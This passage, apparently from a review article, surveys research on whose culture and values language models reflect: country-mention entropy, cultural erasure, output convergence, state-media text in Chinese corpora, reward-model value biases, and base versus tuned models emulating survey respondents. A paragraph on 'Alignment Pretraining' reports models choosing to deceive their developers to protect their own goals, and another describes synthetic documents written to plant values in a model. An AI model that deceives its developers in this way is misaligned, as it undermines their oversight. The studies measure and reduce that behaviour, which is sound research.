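$$E = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $n$ is the number of places and $p_i$ is the share of references to place $i$. A model that named every place equally often would score 1, and a score near 0 would mean that almost all references went to one place. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the base model first and the tuned model second.

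| Model | Japan | United States | Places named | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 | 109 → 174 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 | 91 → 160 | 0.81 → 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 | 95 → 136 | 0.70 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 | 80 → 154 | 0.77 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 | 144 → 127 | 0.66 → 0.60 |
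| OLMo 2 7B | 64 → 163 | 97 → 566 | 102 → 158 | 0.84 → 0.64 |

Tuning increased mentions of Japan in all 12 models in the study, which was the most consistent change. Results for the United States were mixed. It was already the most common country in most of the base models, and tuning reduced its count in five of the 12, including all three Qwen2.5 models, where mentions of China became much more frequent.

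In the OLMo models, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. At that stage, the number of places OLMo 2 7B named rose from 102 to 151, but it mentioned many of them only rarely, and its entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Later stages of tuning didn't restore the base model's more even spread. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that regional bias comes mostly from post-training, particularly from fine-tuning data.

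This conclusion needs qualifying. Gemma 2 9B's entropy rose slightly, and two of the Qwen2.5 models named fewer places after tuning. Entropy can also fall just because a model adds rarely named countries, since the formula divides by $\ln n$. Without that division, Gemma 2 27B's entropy rises from 3.37 before tuning to 3.68 after, so by that measure its references became more varied. OLMo 2 7B's entropy still falls clearly, from 3.88 to 3.16 after fine-tuning.

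The base and tuned models also received different prompts. To get the base models to answer, the researchers showed them four worked examples, two of which named a country, and counted any answer that repeated one of those countries as missing. The base version of Olmo 3 7B had 608 missing or unusable answers out of 1,320, compared with 41 for the tuned version.

References to Japan rose from 35 to 478 in Olmo 3 7B, far more than the increase in usable answers alone would produce. When the researchers gave three tuned OLMo models the same prompt as the base models, the tuned models still often chose Japan and the United States. This comparison covers only English. It also used each provider's default settings, so it doesn't separate the effect of tuning on the probabilities from the effect of decoding.

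### Holidays, songs and local names

Models have not always matched their examples to the language of the prompt. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT in 11 languages to list ten public holidays, ten songs, ten mountains and so on. They used Wikipedia to count how many of each ten came from a culture where people speak that language. The average was 7.3 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. The holidays ChatGPT listed in Chinese included Thanksgiving, Halloween and St Patrick's Day.

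Adding "In the culture of" and the name of the language raised ChatGPT's average from 1.4 to 9.9, so it had learned about the other cultures. A vaguer instruction to consider the culture associated with the language didn't help. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu with comparable amounts of Chinese and English training text, scored 7.6 in Chinese, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4. That fits the text-volume explanation, but the two companies also tuned their models differently.

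The newer models in the previous study chose local settings much more often, but their prompt, unlike "list 10 songs", drew attention to geography by telling them to pick a place. The older study's scoring was also strict for some items. ChatGPT got zero for songs in every non-English language with published scores, but a Korean speaker who asks for ten songs might be happy with some English ones.

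A model can also favor foreign names where only a local one makes sense. For *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) collected 19,530 names of dishes, drinks, people, authors, places and sports clubs in nine Asian languages. They took sentences from social media, such as one about what the writer must try on a trip to Korea, and removed the name. They then paired each Western name with each local one and scored a model by the share of pairs in which it gave the Western name a higher probability.

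In sentences that only a local name could sensibly complete, the four open models favored a non-local name at rates mostly between 30% and 40%. A model that understood the context should have had a rate close to zero. The rates were only slightly higher for sentences that would suit a name from any culture. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, perhaps because its developers had more relevant training text.

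These scores partly reflect how common and how long the names are. The researchers sampled names at random, so an obscure regional dish could score lower than pizza in almost any sentence. They also multiplied the probabilities of a name's tokens, which lowers the scores of names that the software splits into many tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token name scores 0.25 and a four-token name about 0.06.

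How often a culture appears in training text affects what a model writes about it, even when the prompt names the culture. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B write about the food and clothing of 110 cultures and traced the items it mentioned to its training text. The model mentioned more items it had memorized as belonging to a culture when that culture appeared often in the text, and it mentioned no such items for some rare cultures. It also tended to mention extremely common items whatever the culture.

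### Omission and simplification

Counting countries shows whether a culture appears, but not how the model describes it. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, call leaving a culture out "omission" and describing it too simply "simplification". They tested for omission by asking Google's PaLM 2 which city to visit, given an interest such as art, history or museums. Of 280 answers, 49% mentioned a city in Southern Europe and 41% one in East Asia. None mentioned a city in Western, Central or Eastern Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or most of the Pacific islands.

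Some regions with high totals had little variety in cities. London was the only Northern European city the model recommended, and Paris received 94% of the references to Western Europe. South Asian cities came up mainly when the user wanted a spiritual journey.

The sampling temperature, which the researchers set to 0.7, could account for some of the zeros. At that setting, if one option had a 2% probability and the only alternative had 98%, the first would come up only about 0.4% of the time. It is also unclear what a fair set of recommendations would look like. A traveler who likes museums may well want to go to Paris, so regions' shares of the world's population are a poor benchmark here.

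To test for simplification, Qadri and colleagues had PaLM write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and three raters marked the themes in each description. European and North American cities scored highest for culture, which included art, architecture and museums. Nine of the ten cities with the lowest scores for culture were in Africa and Asia, as were seven of the ten with the highest scores for economic themes such as growth and poverty. A reader could learn that Lagos is a center of business but very little about its music or art. PaLM is an old model, and the researchers note that the raters may have lacked the background to judge descriptions of so many places.

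### Similar answers from different models

Switching to another company's model may not change which culture users see reflected in the answers, since most of the eight models in the open-question study favored the same two countries. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similar convergence in more general writing. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum.

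The models generated these answers at a temperature of 1.0, so low temperature can't explain their similarity. Even at a temperature of 2.0, with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 81% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.7.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that these figures lack a suitable comparison (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026). Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look fairly similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after this comparison. In the critics' own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

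Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing human comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They took 390 prompts that volunteers had already answered, in 13 languages, and gave them to 23 open models. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for two different people and 0.857 for repeated answers from a single model. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. Each prompt had only about three human answers, and the people who write answers for a chatbot project may not be typical of their countries.

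The gap in variety between repeated answers from one model and answers from different people tended to be larger in languages that the model handled well. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that models name more countries in languages with more web text, because that study counted countries across 1,320 different questions, while Davey and colleagues compared answers to the same question. A model could name many countries overall and still mention Japan every time it is asked about tea. Some of the apparent variety is also incoherent text, which the smallest models produced in several languages.

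### What writing suggestions do to users' text

A model's default culture can also affect what people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favorite food, a favorite festival and a public figure, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

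The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A simple classifier guessed the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because the reduction in errors in the Indian texts was not statistically significant.

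The suggestions had less effect on what Indians chose to write about. Almost the same proportion wrote about Christmas without suggestions (three of 24) as with them (five of 36). Without suggestions, 54% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44% with them, but the groups were too small for this difference to mean much. The descriptions changed more noticeably. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while one with suggestions wrote about family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

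Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions pushed Indians towards American writing. They compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. The suggestions brought Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, and American texts 0.12 standard deviations closer to unassisted Indian writing.

This difference is small, and some of it may come from how much each group used the tool. Suggestions made up 53% of the Indian participants' text and 42% of the Americans'. The texts also became more alike within each country, as expected when everyone accepts phrases from the same model, so some of the shift may be towards GPT-4o's own style rather than American writing. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) extends this work to complete drafts, where users start from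 the model's text instead of their own.

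## Training experiments: does changing the text change the values

Surveys can show whose answers a model's answers resemble, but not whether the training text caused the resemblance. To test that, researchers change the text and see whether the answers change. Pretraining a large model many times costs too much, so they train small models from scratch or train an existing model further on extra text. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and three colleagues published a paper on how political biases pass from pretraining data into language models and the tasks people use them for. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites it as earlier work.

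The most drastic change is to replace the entire corpus. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters continued with a hostile stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. But the prompt named the topic, so the sample shows what the model can write, not its default stance. A larger model from the same project continued a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", with a birth notice.

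Even a model like this may not represent the people of its period. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, warns that the written record is a biased sample of past behavior and that a model trained on texts may not capture how their writers thought.

### State media in Chinese training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most detailed work on a single group's influence, in this case a government's. Five of its six studies are about China, where the state scripts some news articles centrally and both party and commercial newspapers print them. The researchers combined about 531,000 such articles with 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought, and call the combined set state-coordinated media.

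They then looked for the same five-word sequences in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped heavily with a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%. Between 3% and 24% of documents that named a political leader or institution matched, depending on the name. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

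The matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but this overstates the difference because it compares passages found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

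In the mixture formula, a group's weight depends on the topic. Here, a few officials have a large weight on politics and a much smaller one on sport. CulturaX's creators had already removed duplicates, but much of the scripted text probably survived because web pages quote parts of it alongside other material, so each page looks different.

Because an open corpus does not show what companies train on, Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The companies' training text probably contained these phrases, but completing them does not show that a model favors the government that wrote them.

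### Adding scripted news to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with little Chinese in its training text, more pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
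- random web pages from CulturaX, after removing any with signs of state-coordinated text

They saved each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, and tuned every saved version on the same set of mostly English instructions. They then asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version of Llama that had received the tuning but no extra pretraining, and chose the answer more favorable to China. If the extra text had made no difference, the new models would have won about half the comparisons.

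After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model gave the more favorable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. Unscripted news and random web pages also made the answers more favorable, but by less, so part of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind. The difference between scripted and unscripted news is better evidence that the government's wording mattered, although the two were matched only on broad topics such as business or local politics.

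The models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?" illustrate the difference. The original model and the one trained on random web pages both answered yes. After 64,000 examples, the model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese in the training text.

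A win rate of 80% measures how often the answers became more favorable, but it doesn't measure how much they changed. The experiment also differs from commercial training in ways that could exaggerate the effect. The researchers trained Llama on the scripted news last, and recent text tends to influence models most, whereas a company would mix such articles into trillions of other tokens. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the tuning instructions into Chinese, so post-training in the user's language may counteract some of it. But they found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. All the questions were about governments and leaders, so the results don't show that the same amount of text would change a model's answers about divorce or religion.

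### Language audits in 38 countries

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that readers could not tell the original language. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for other questions. When language models did the judging, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

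Commercial models also gave more favorable answers in Chinese when the questions came from real users. The researchers took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These audits can't separate the influence of state media from other differences between languages. Many people who write in Chinese may sincerely approve of their government, and censorship keeps some of its critics out of the text. A model might also infer from the language that the user is Chinese and adjust its answer, much as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study adjusted to a user's party. Developers' choices also matter. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favorable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts, and the difference appeared in English too.

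The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 other countries, such as Denmark and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. The researchers gave two GPT and two Claude models 4,941 prompts about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more favorable the answers in its national language tended to be compared with those in English. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the national language produced slightly less favorable answers.

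A general tendency to be more positive in certain languages doesn't explain this, because the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. But countries with little press freedom also differ from Denmark in wealth, in how much text their people put online and in how safely those people can criticize a leader. The study could not vary press freedom while holding these constant. It also can't distinguish a state that fills the web with its own articles from one that only silences its critics.

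Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains all of them. The training experiment makes that explanation credible, but nobody has measured how much of the gap between languages in a commercial model comes from state-coordinated text. The audited models are now old, so the researchers repeated the phrase-completion test and both kinds of audit with models current in 2026, and they report the same results on a companion website.

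### Reward models built on Llama and Gemma

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training replaces any leanings a model gets from pretraining with the preferences of the people who compare answers. They studied reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on preference pairs.

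The researchers took ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked each model 27 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and 27 about the worst thing. They had the model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer, then ranked the tokens by score. They also used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

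For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43), so the two families' rankings overlapped a good deal. The Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. On average, their ten top-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

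Different preference data can't fully explain this. In one case, the same developer used the same data to train one reward model on Gemma and another on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the next-token probabilities of small Llama and Gemma models, both before and after tuning. To find the words that separated two models most, they needed a score that ignored very unlikely tokens. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the score is

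$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

The difference between the logarithms shows which model favors the token, and the average probability shows how much that matters in practice. A word that rises from 10% in Gemma to 40% in Llama scores 0.35. A junk token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger ratio but scores only about 0.000003. Among about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

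The researchers then trained their own reward models from small tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. With 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and leveled off about a third of the way through without closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either of the other two.

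Another team's reward models still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The team's method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

This is good evidence that some values come from the base model, but it does not link them to a population. Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and training methods as well as text, and their developers have not released all of their training text. "Freedom" could rank highly because of American political writing, advertising or a filter that favored certain kinds of pages. The researchers also did not compare the rankings with answers from any group of people. To trace the difference to a population, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models on text by different groups, then ask the models and the groups the same questions.

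One-word answers are also a limited measure of values. The family that ranked words about loyalty, authority and sanctity higher as the greatest thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing. That looks more like a preference for certain words than a moral outlook, although the agency and communion results don't have this problem.

### Moral distinctions before post-training

A base model might distinguish between several moral outlooks without having a particular one itself. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in the internal activity of seven base models and their tuned versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

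They found a direction in a model's activity for each moral concern by comparing its average activity on about 200 short scenarios with its average on other scenarios, much as Dang and colleagues did for activation steering. They then gave the model Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern and measured how far each post moved its activity along that direction. The score is $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\mathbf{h}$ is the activity after the last token.

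In all seven base models, the scores separated posts about each of the five concerns from comparison posts, though the separation may be weak in some cases. Yu and colleagues report only that a relevant post outscored a comparison post more than 55% of the time (chance is 50%). They took each figure from the layer of the network that separated the posts best.

Post-training strengthened the care distinction in Llama 3.1 8B and the sanctity distinction in Mistral 7B, but weakened all five distinctions in Qwen2.5 7B. Pushing a model's activity along a direction also changed its answers to a moral questionnaire, usually in proportion to the push, so the directions affect what models express.

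This result supports the view that pretraining teaches moral distinctions. But recognizing a moral concern is different from endorsing it, so the result is closer to evidence of knowledge than of a default stance. It does not show whose morality the model expresses.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) found a related split in party politics. When researchers pushed a base model's internal activity in a progressive direction, it wrote progressive advocacy, and when they pushed it in an anti-Biden direction, it wrote dismissively about diversity programs. The tuned version's text stayed balanced under the same pushes, although its internal activity still contained the partisan directions.

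### Training concern for animals

Developers can also write documents to instill a particular value. For *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) had a Gemini model write about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, in which organizations get better results by considering animals' welfare. Many also claimed that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. None told the reader to care about animals. The researchers trained one copy of a tuned Llama 3.1 8B on such documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

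They tested both models on 26 questions about topics such as farming and wildlife, and another model graded the answers. They then trained both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals to see whether the effect lasted.

| Unrelated examples added | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

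The documents worked much better than the answers at first, but their advantage had practically disappeared after the model was trained on 5,000 unrelated examples. The amount of text, and not only its form, could explain the initial difference, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens that the model learned to predict and the answers contained 0.19 million.

A separate comparison gives better evidence that the content mattered. A model trained on documents about animal welfare scored 55.7%, compared with 44.8% for one trained on similar documents about urban density. It also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and this difference lasted through later training.

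The scores may be unreliable because the same version of Gemini wrote the documents and marked the answers, and nobody has checked its marks against human experts'. Models trained on documents that Grok or Claude wrote from the same instructions scored eight to nine points lower than models trained on Gemini's. Gemini may have written better documents, or it may have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own writing.

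*Alignment Pretraining* tested a similar idea from the start of training, and its effects lasted longer. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with different amounts of text about AI. They asked each base model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant, one of them harmful, such as deceiving its developers to protect its own goals. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%.

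Documents about badly behaved AI had a weaker effect. They raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51% on questions about situations the documents had covered, but made no difference on other questions, where both models chose the harmful action 40% of the time. The good examples lowered that rate to 6% on those other questions. More text in favor of something therefore doesn't always shift a model's answers by a predictable amount.

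All the models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples still chose the harmful action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded because they added documents to a model that had already been tuned, whereas these researchers added them before any tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also used far less text, about 5 million tokens of documents about animals compared with more than 5 billion about well-behaved AI in the other study.

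## Whether base models reflect human opinion better than tuned models

Researchers can use a language model to gauge public opinion in two ways. In emulation, the model answers a question many times as individual respondents, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model directly gives the percentage of people who would choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models are better at emulation and that tuned models are mostly better at estimation. They argue that earlier studies had conflicting results partly because some measured emulation and others measured estimation.

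### Interviews and percentages

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B with their tuned versions. They used 59 four-option questions about the economy that Pew had asked its American Trends Panel in September 2019. Each model answered for seven groups: Americans in general, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

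In the emulation test, the models never saw the answer options, so a preference for the letter A could not affect the results. Each base model continued an interview transcript by writing the participant's next reply. To emulate a Democrat, for example, the transcript opened with the participant saying they were one. Each tuned model was told to answer as a person with the given trait. The models wrote 100 replies to each question, and another language model matched the replies to Pew's options. The matching model agreed with a human judge on 74% of a sample of 200.

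The table gives the average error over the seven conditions. Lower is better.

| Model | Emulation: Wasserstein | Emulation: total variation | Estimation: Wasserstein | Estimation: total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.457 | 0.263 | 0.492 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.703 | 0.458 | 0.422 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.415 | 0.248 | 0.605 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.573 | 0.372 | 0.603 | 0.285 |
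| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.443 | 0.274 | 0.460 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.643 | 0.427 | 0.347 | 0.185 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 |

The base models emulated better than their tuned versions under all seven conditions and on both measures. Tuning improved estimation in the two larger models and made almost no difference in the smallest. The tuned Olmo 3 32B's estimates had the lowest errors in the table, so a researcher who only needs percentages has little reason to use a base model.

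The tuned models emulated people badly because they kept giving much the same reply. Two replies from a tuned model had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word phrases as two replies from its base model. The tuned models repeated themselves this much even though the researchers raised their temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety and, when the models were emulating Americans in general, instructed them to reflect the full range of American opinion.

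Base and tuned models also made opposite errors about how much groups differ. The researchers measured the distance between the answers of every pair of groups, both in the survey and in the models' replies. The base models shrank these distances to about 70% of their real size, and the tuned models roughly doubled them. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agreed with a statement, a typical base model would show a 14-point gap, and a typical tuned model would show a 40-point gap.

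The base models were also better at ranking the pairs of groups from most alike to most different. Their rankings correlated with the real ranking at 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models. These correlations are rough, because six groups make only 15 pairs and some groups overlap, such as Democrats and very liberal people. Party also divides Americans sharply on the economy, so the models might track group differences less well on other subjects.

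### How base models compare with a guess

The base models' emulated answers still matched public opinion poorly. They beat a guess of equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons (three models under seven conditions) on total variation. They beat it in 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance, so their wrong answers tended to be close to the popular ones.

Six of the 11 wins were for Democrats and very liberal people, and none were for Republicans or very conservative people. But the base models' errors for very conservative people (0.270 to 0.284) were only slightly larger than for very liberal people (0.253 to 0.281). The main difference is that very liberal people's answers were less evenly spread, so guessing equal shares was less accurate for them. The tuned Olmo 3 32B's estimates were better than guessing equal shares under all seven conditions.

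*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of questions, combining 20 datasets that include moral dilemmas, personality tests and opinion surveys, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model scores 0 if it predicts people's responses no better than a guess that gives every answer an equal share, and 100 if it matches them perfectly. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered the score once normalized entropy, the measure of disagreement, passed about 0.8.

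For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 means about 76% of people give one answer and 24% the other. The invented poll about business executives has an entropy of 0.92, so tuning would probably make a model worse at predicting it.

The comparison mixes the two tasks, because Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for the base models but had the tuned models write percentages. The tuned models were therefore tested with the method that suits them and still did worse on the most divisive questions. However, a base model that spread its answers evenly because it hadn't learned how people answer would also do best on those questions, which makes the result weaker evidence for base models. Model size also mattered. The tuned version of OLMo 2 7B scored −21, far worse than guessing, while the tuned Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score of any model, 41.

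In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether tuned models have trouble producing varied answers even when they have all the information they need. They gave models the exact probabilities to follow, such as choosing one option 70% of the time and another 30%. They ran each prompt 200 times and measured the error as total variation, averaged over five such targets. The error rose from 0.19 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.34 in the tuned version, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B.

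In OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't explain this, because a version of the Qwen base model with trillions more tokens of pretraining, mainly for coding, had an error of only 0.17. When Jang and colleagues added the changes that tuning makes to a model's internal numbers a quarter at a time, the error also rose with the amount added. But the base models were unreliable too, and all three missed both of the uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30.

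GPT-4o showed the same weakness on 100 Pew questions. The distance between its answers and the public's was 0.46 when it answered as 100 different Americans, and 0.22 when it wrote the percentage of Americans who would choose each answer. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base version, so nobody outside the company can measure how much of this weakness came from tuning.

### Why tuning narrows a model's answers

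The form of the training examples is part of the explanation. Pretraining leads a model to match the mix of answers in its training text. In supervised fine-tuning, a question usually appears with one answer, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer all of the probability.

Reinforcement learning narrows answers in another way. It raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward, but penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. Dierking and colleagues give the standard formula for the best compromise:

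$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts compared with staying close to the base model.

The rewards usually come from a reward model, which assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends on the difference between their rewards:

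$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 55% of annotators prefer A, the fitted difference is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. Suppose the model gave A and B equal probability before training. The odds of A are then multiplied by $e^{0.20\beta}$, with these results:

| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
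| 20 | 98% | 2% |

With $\beta = 1$, the model gives each answer as often as annotators preferred it, but with $\beta = 10$, an answer that 45% of annotators preferred appears only 12% of the time, even though the reward model has measured their preferences correctly.

Hu and colleagues relate this to what each kind of training penalizes. Pretraining penalizes a model for ruling out a minority view, but reinforcement learning lets it drop one with little penalty as long as its other answers score well. They found that a Llama model tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments predicted behavior better than its base model and kept more of the base model's ability on divisive questions. Tuning on human responses doesn't always work. The small models that Zhang and colleagues tuned on individual World Values Survey answers lost most of the variety in their responses.

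Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Tuning gives a model the character of a helpful assistant, and when asked to answer as a Republican, the model may produce an assistant's impression of a Republican. This could explain both the exaggerated differences between groups and the repetition. They note that a simpler explanation would be a general loss of variety, with no assistant character involved.

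### Who the annotators are

Companies have published little about the people who compare answers for tuning. The few descriptions, such as those of Anthropic's mostly North American annotators and the young graduates who compared answers for InstructGPT, are several years old. Annotators who make more comparisons have more influence, so a few busy workers can outweigh many others, as prolific writers do in pretraining text.

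Suppose 45% of the public but 55% of annotators prefer a certain answer. With $\beta = 10$ and an even starting point, the tuned model will give that answer 88% of the time. If the annotators matched the public exactly, the model would give it 12% of the time, which is also far from 45%. More representative annotators can therefore correct which answer a model favors without making it reflect how divided the public is.

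When there are three or more answers, the one with the highest reward may be the favorite of only a few people, because the reward resembles a Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell described in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In the invented example below, annotators rank three answers to the question about sex between unmarried adults.

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
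|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Acceptable | Depends | Unacceptable |
| 35% | Unacceptable | Depends | Acceptable |
| 25% | Depends | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

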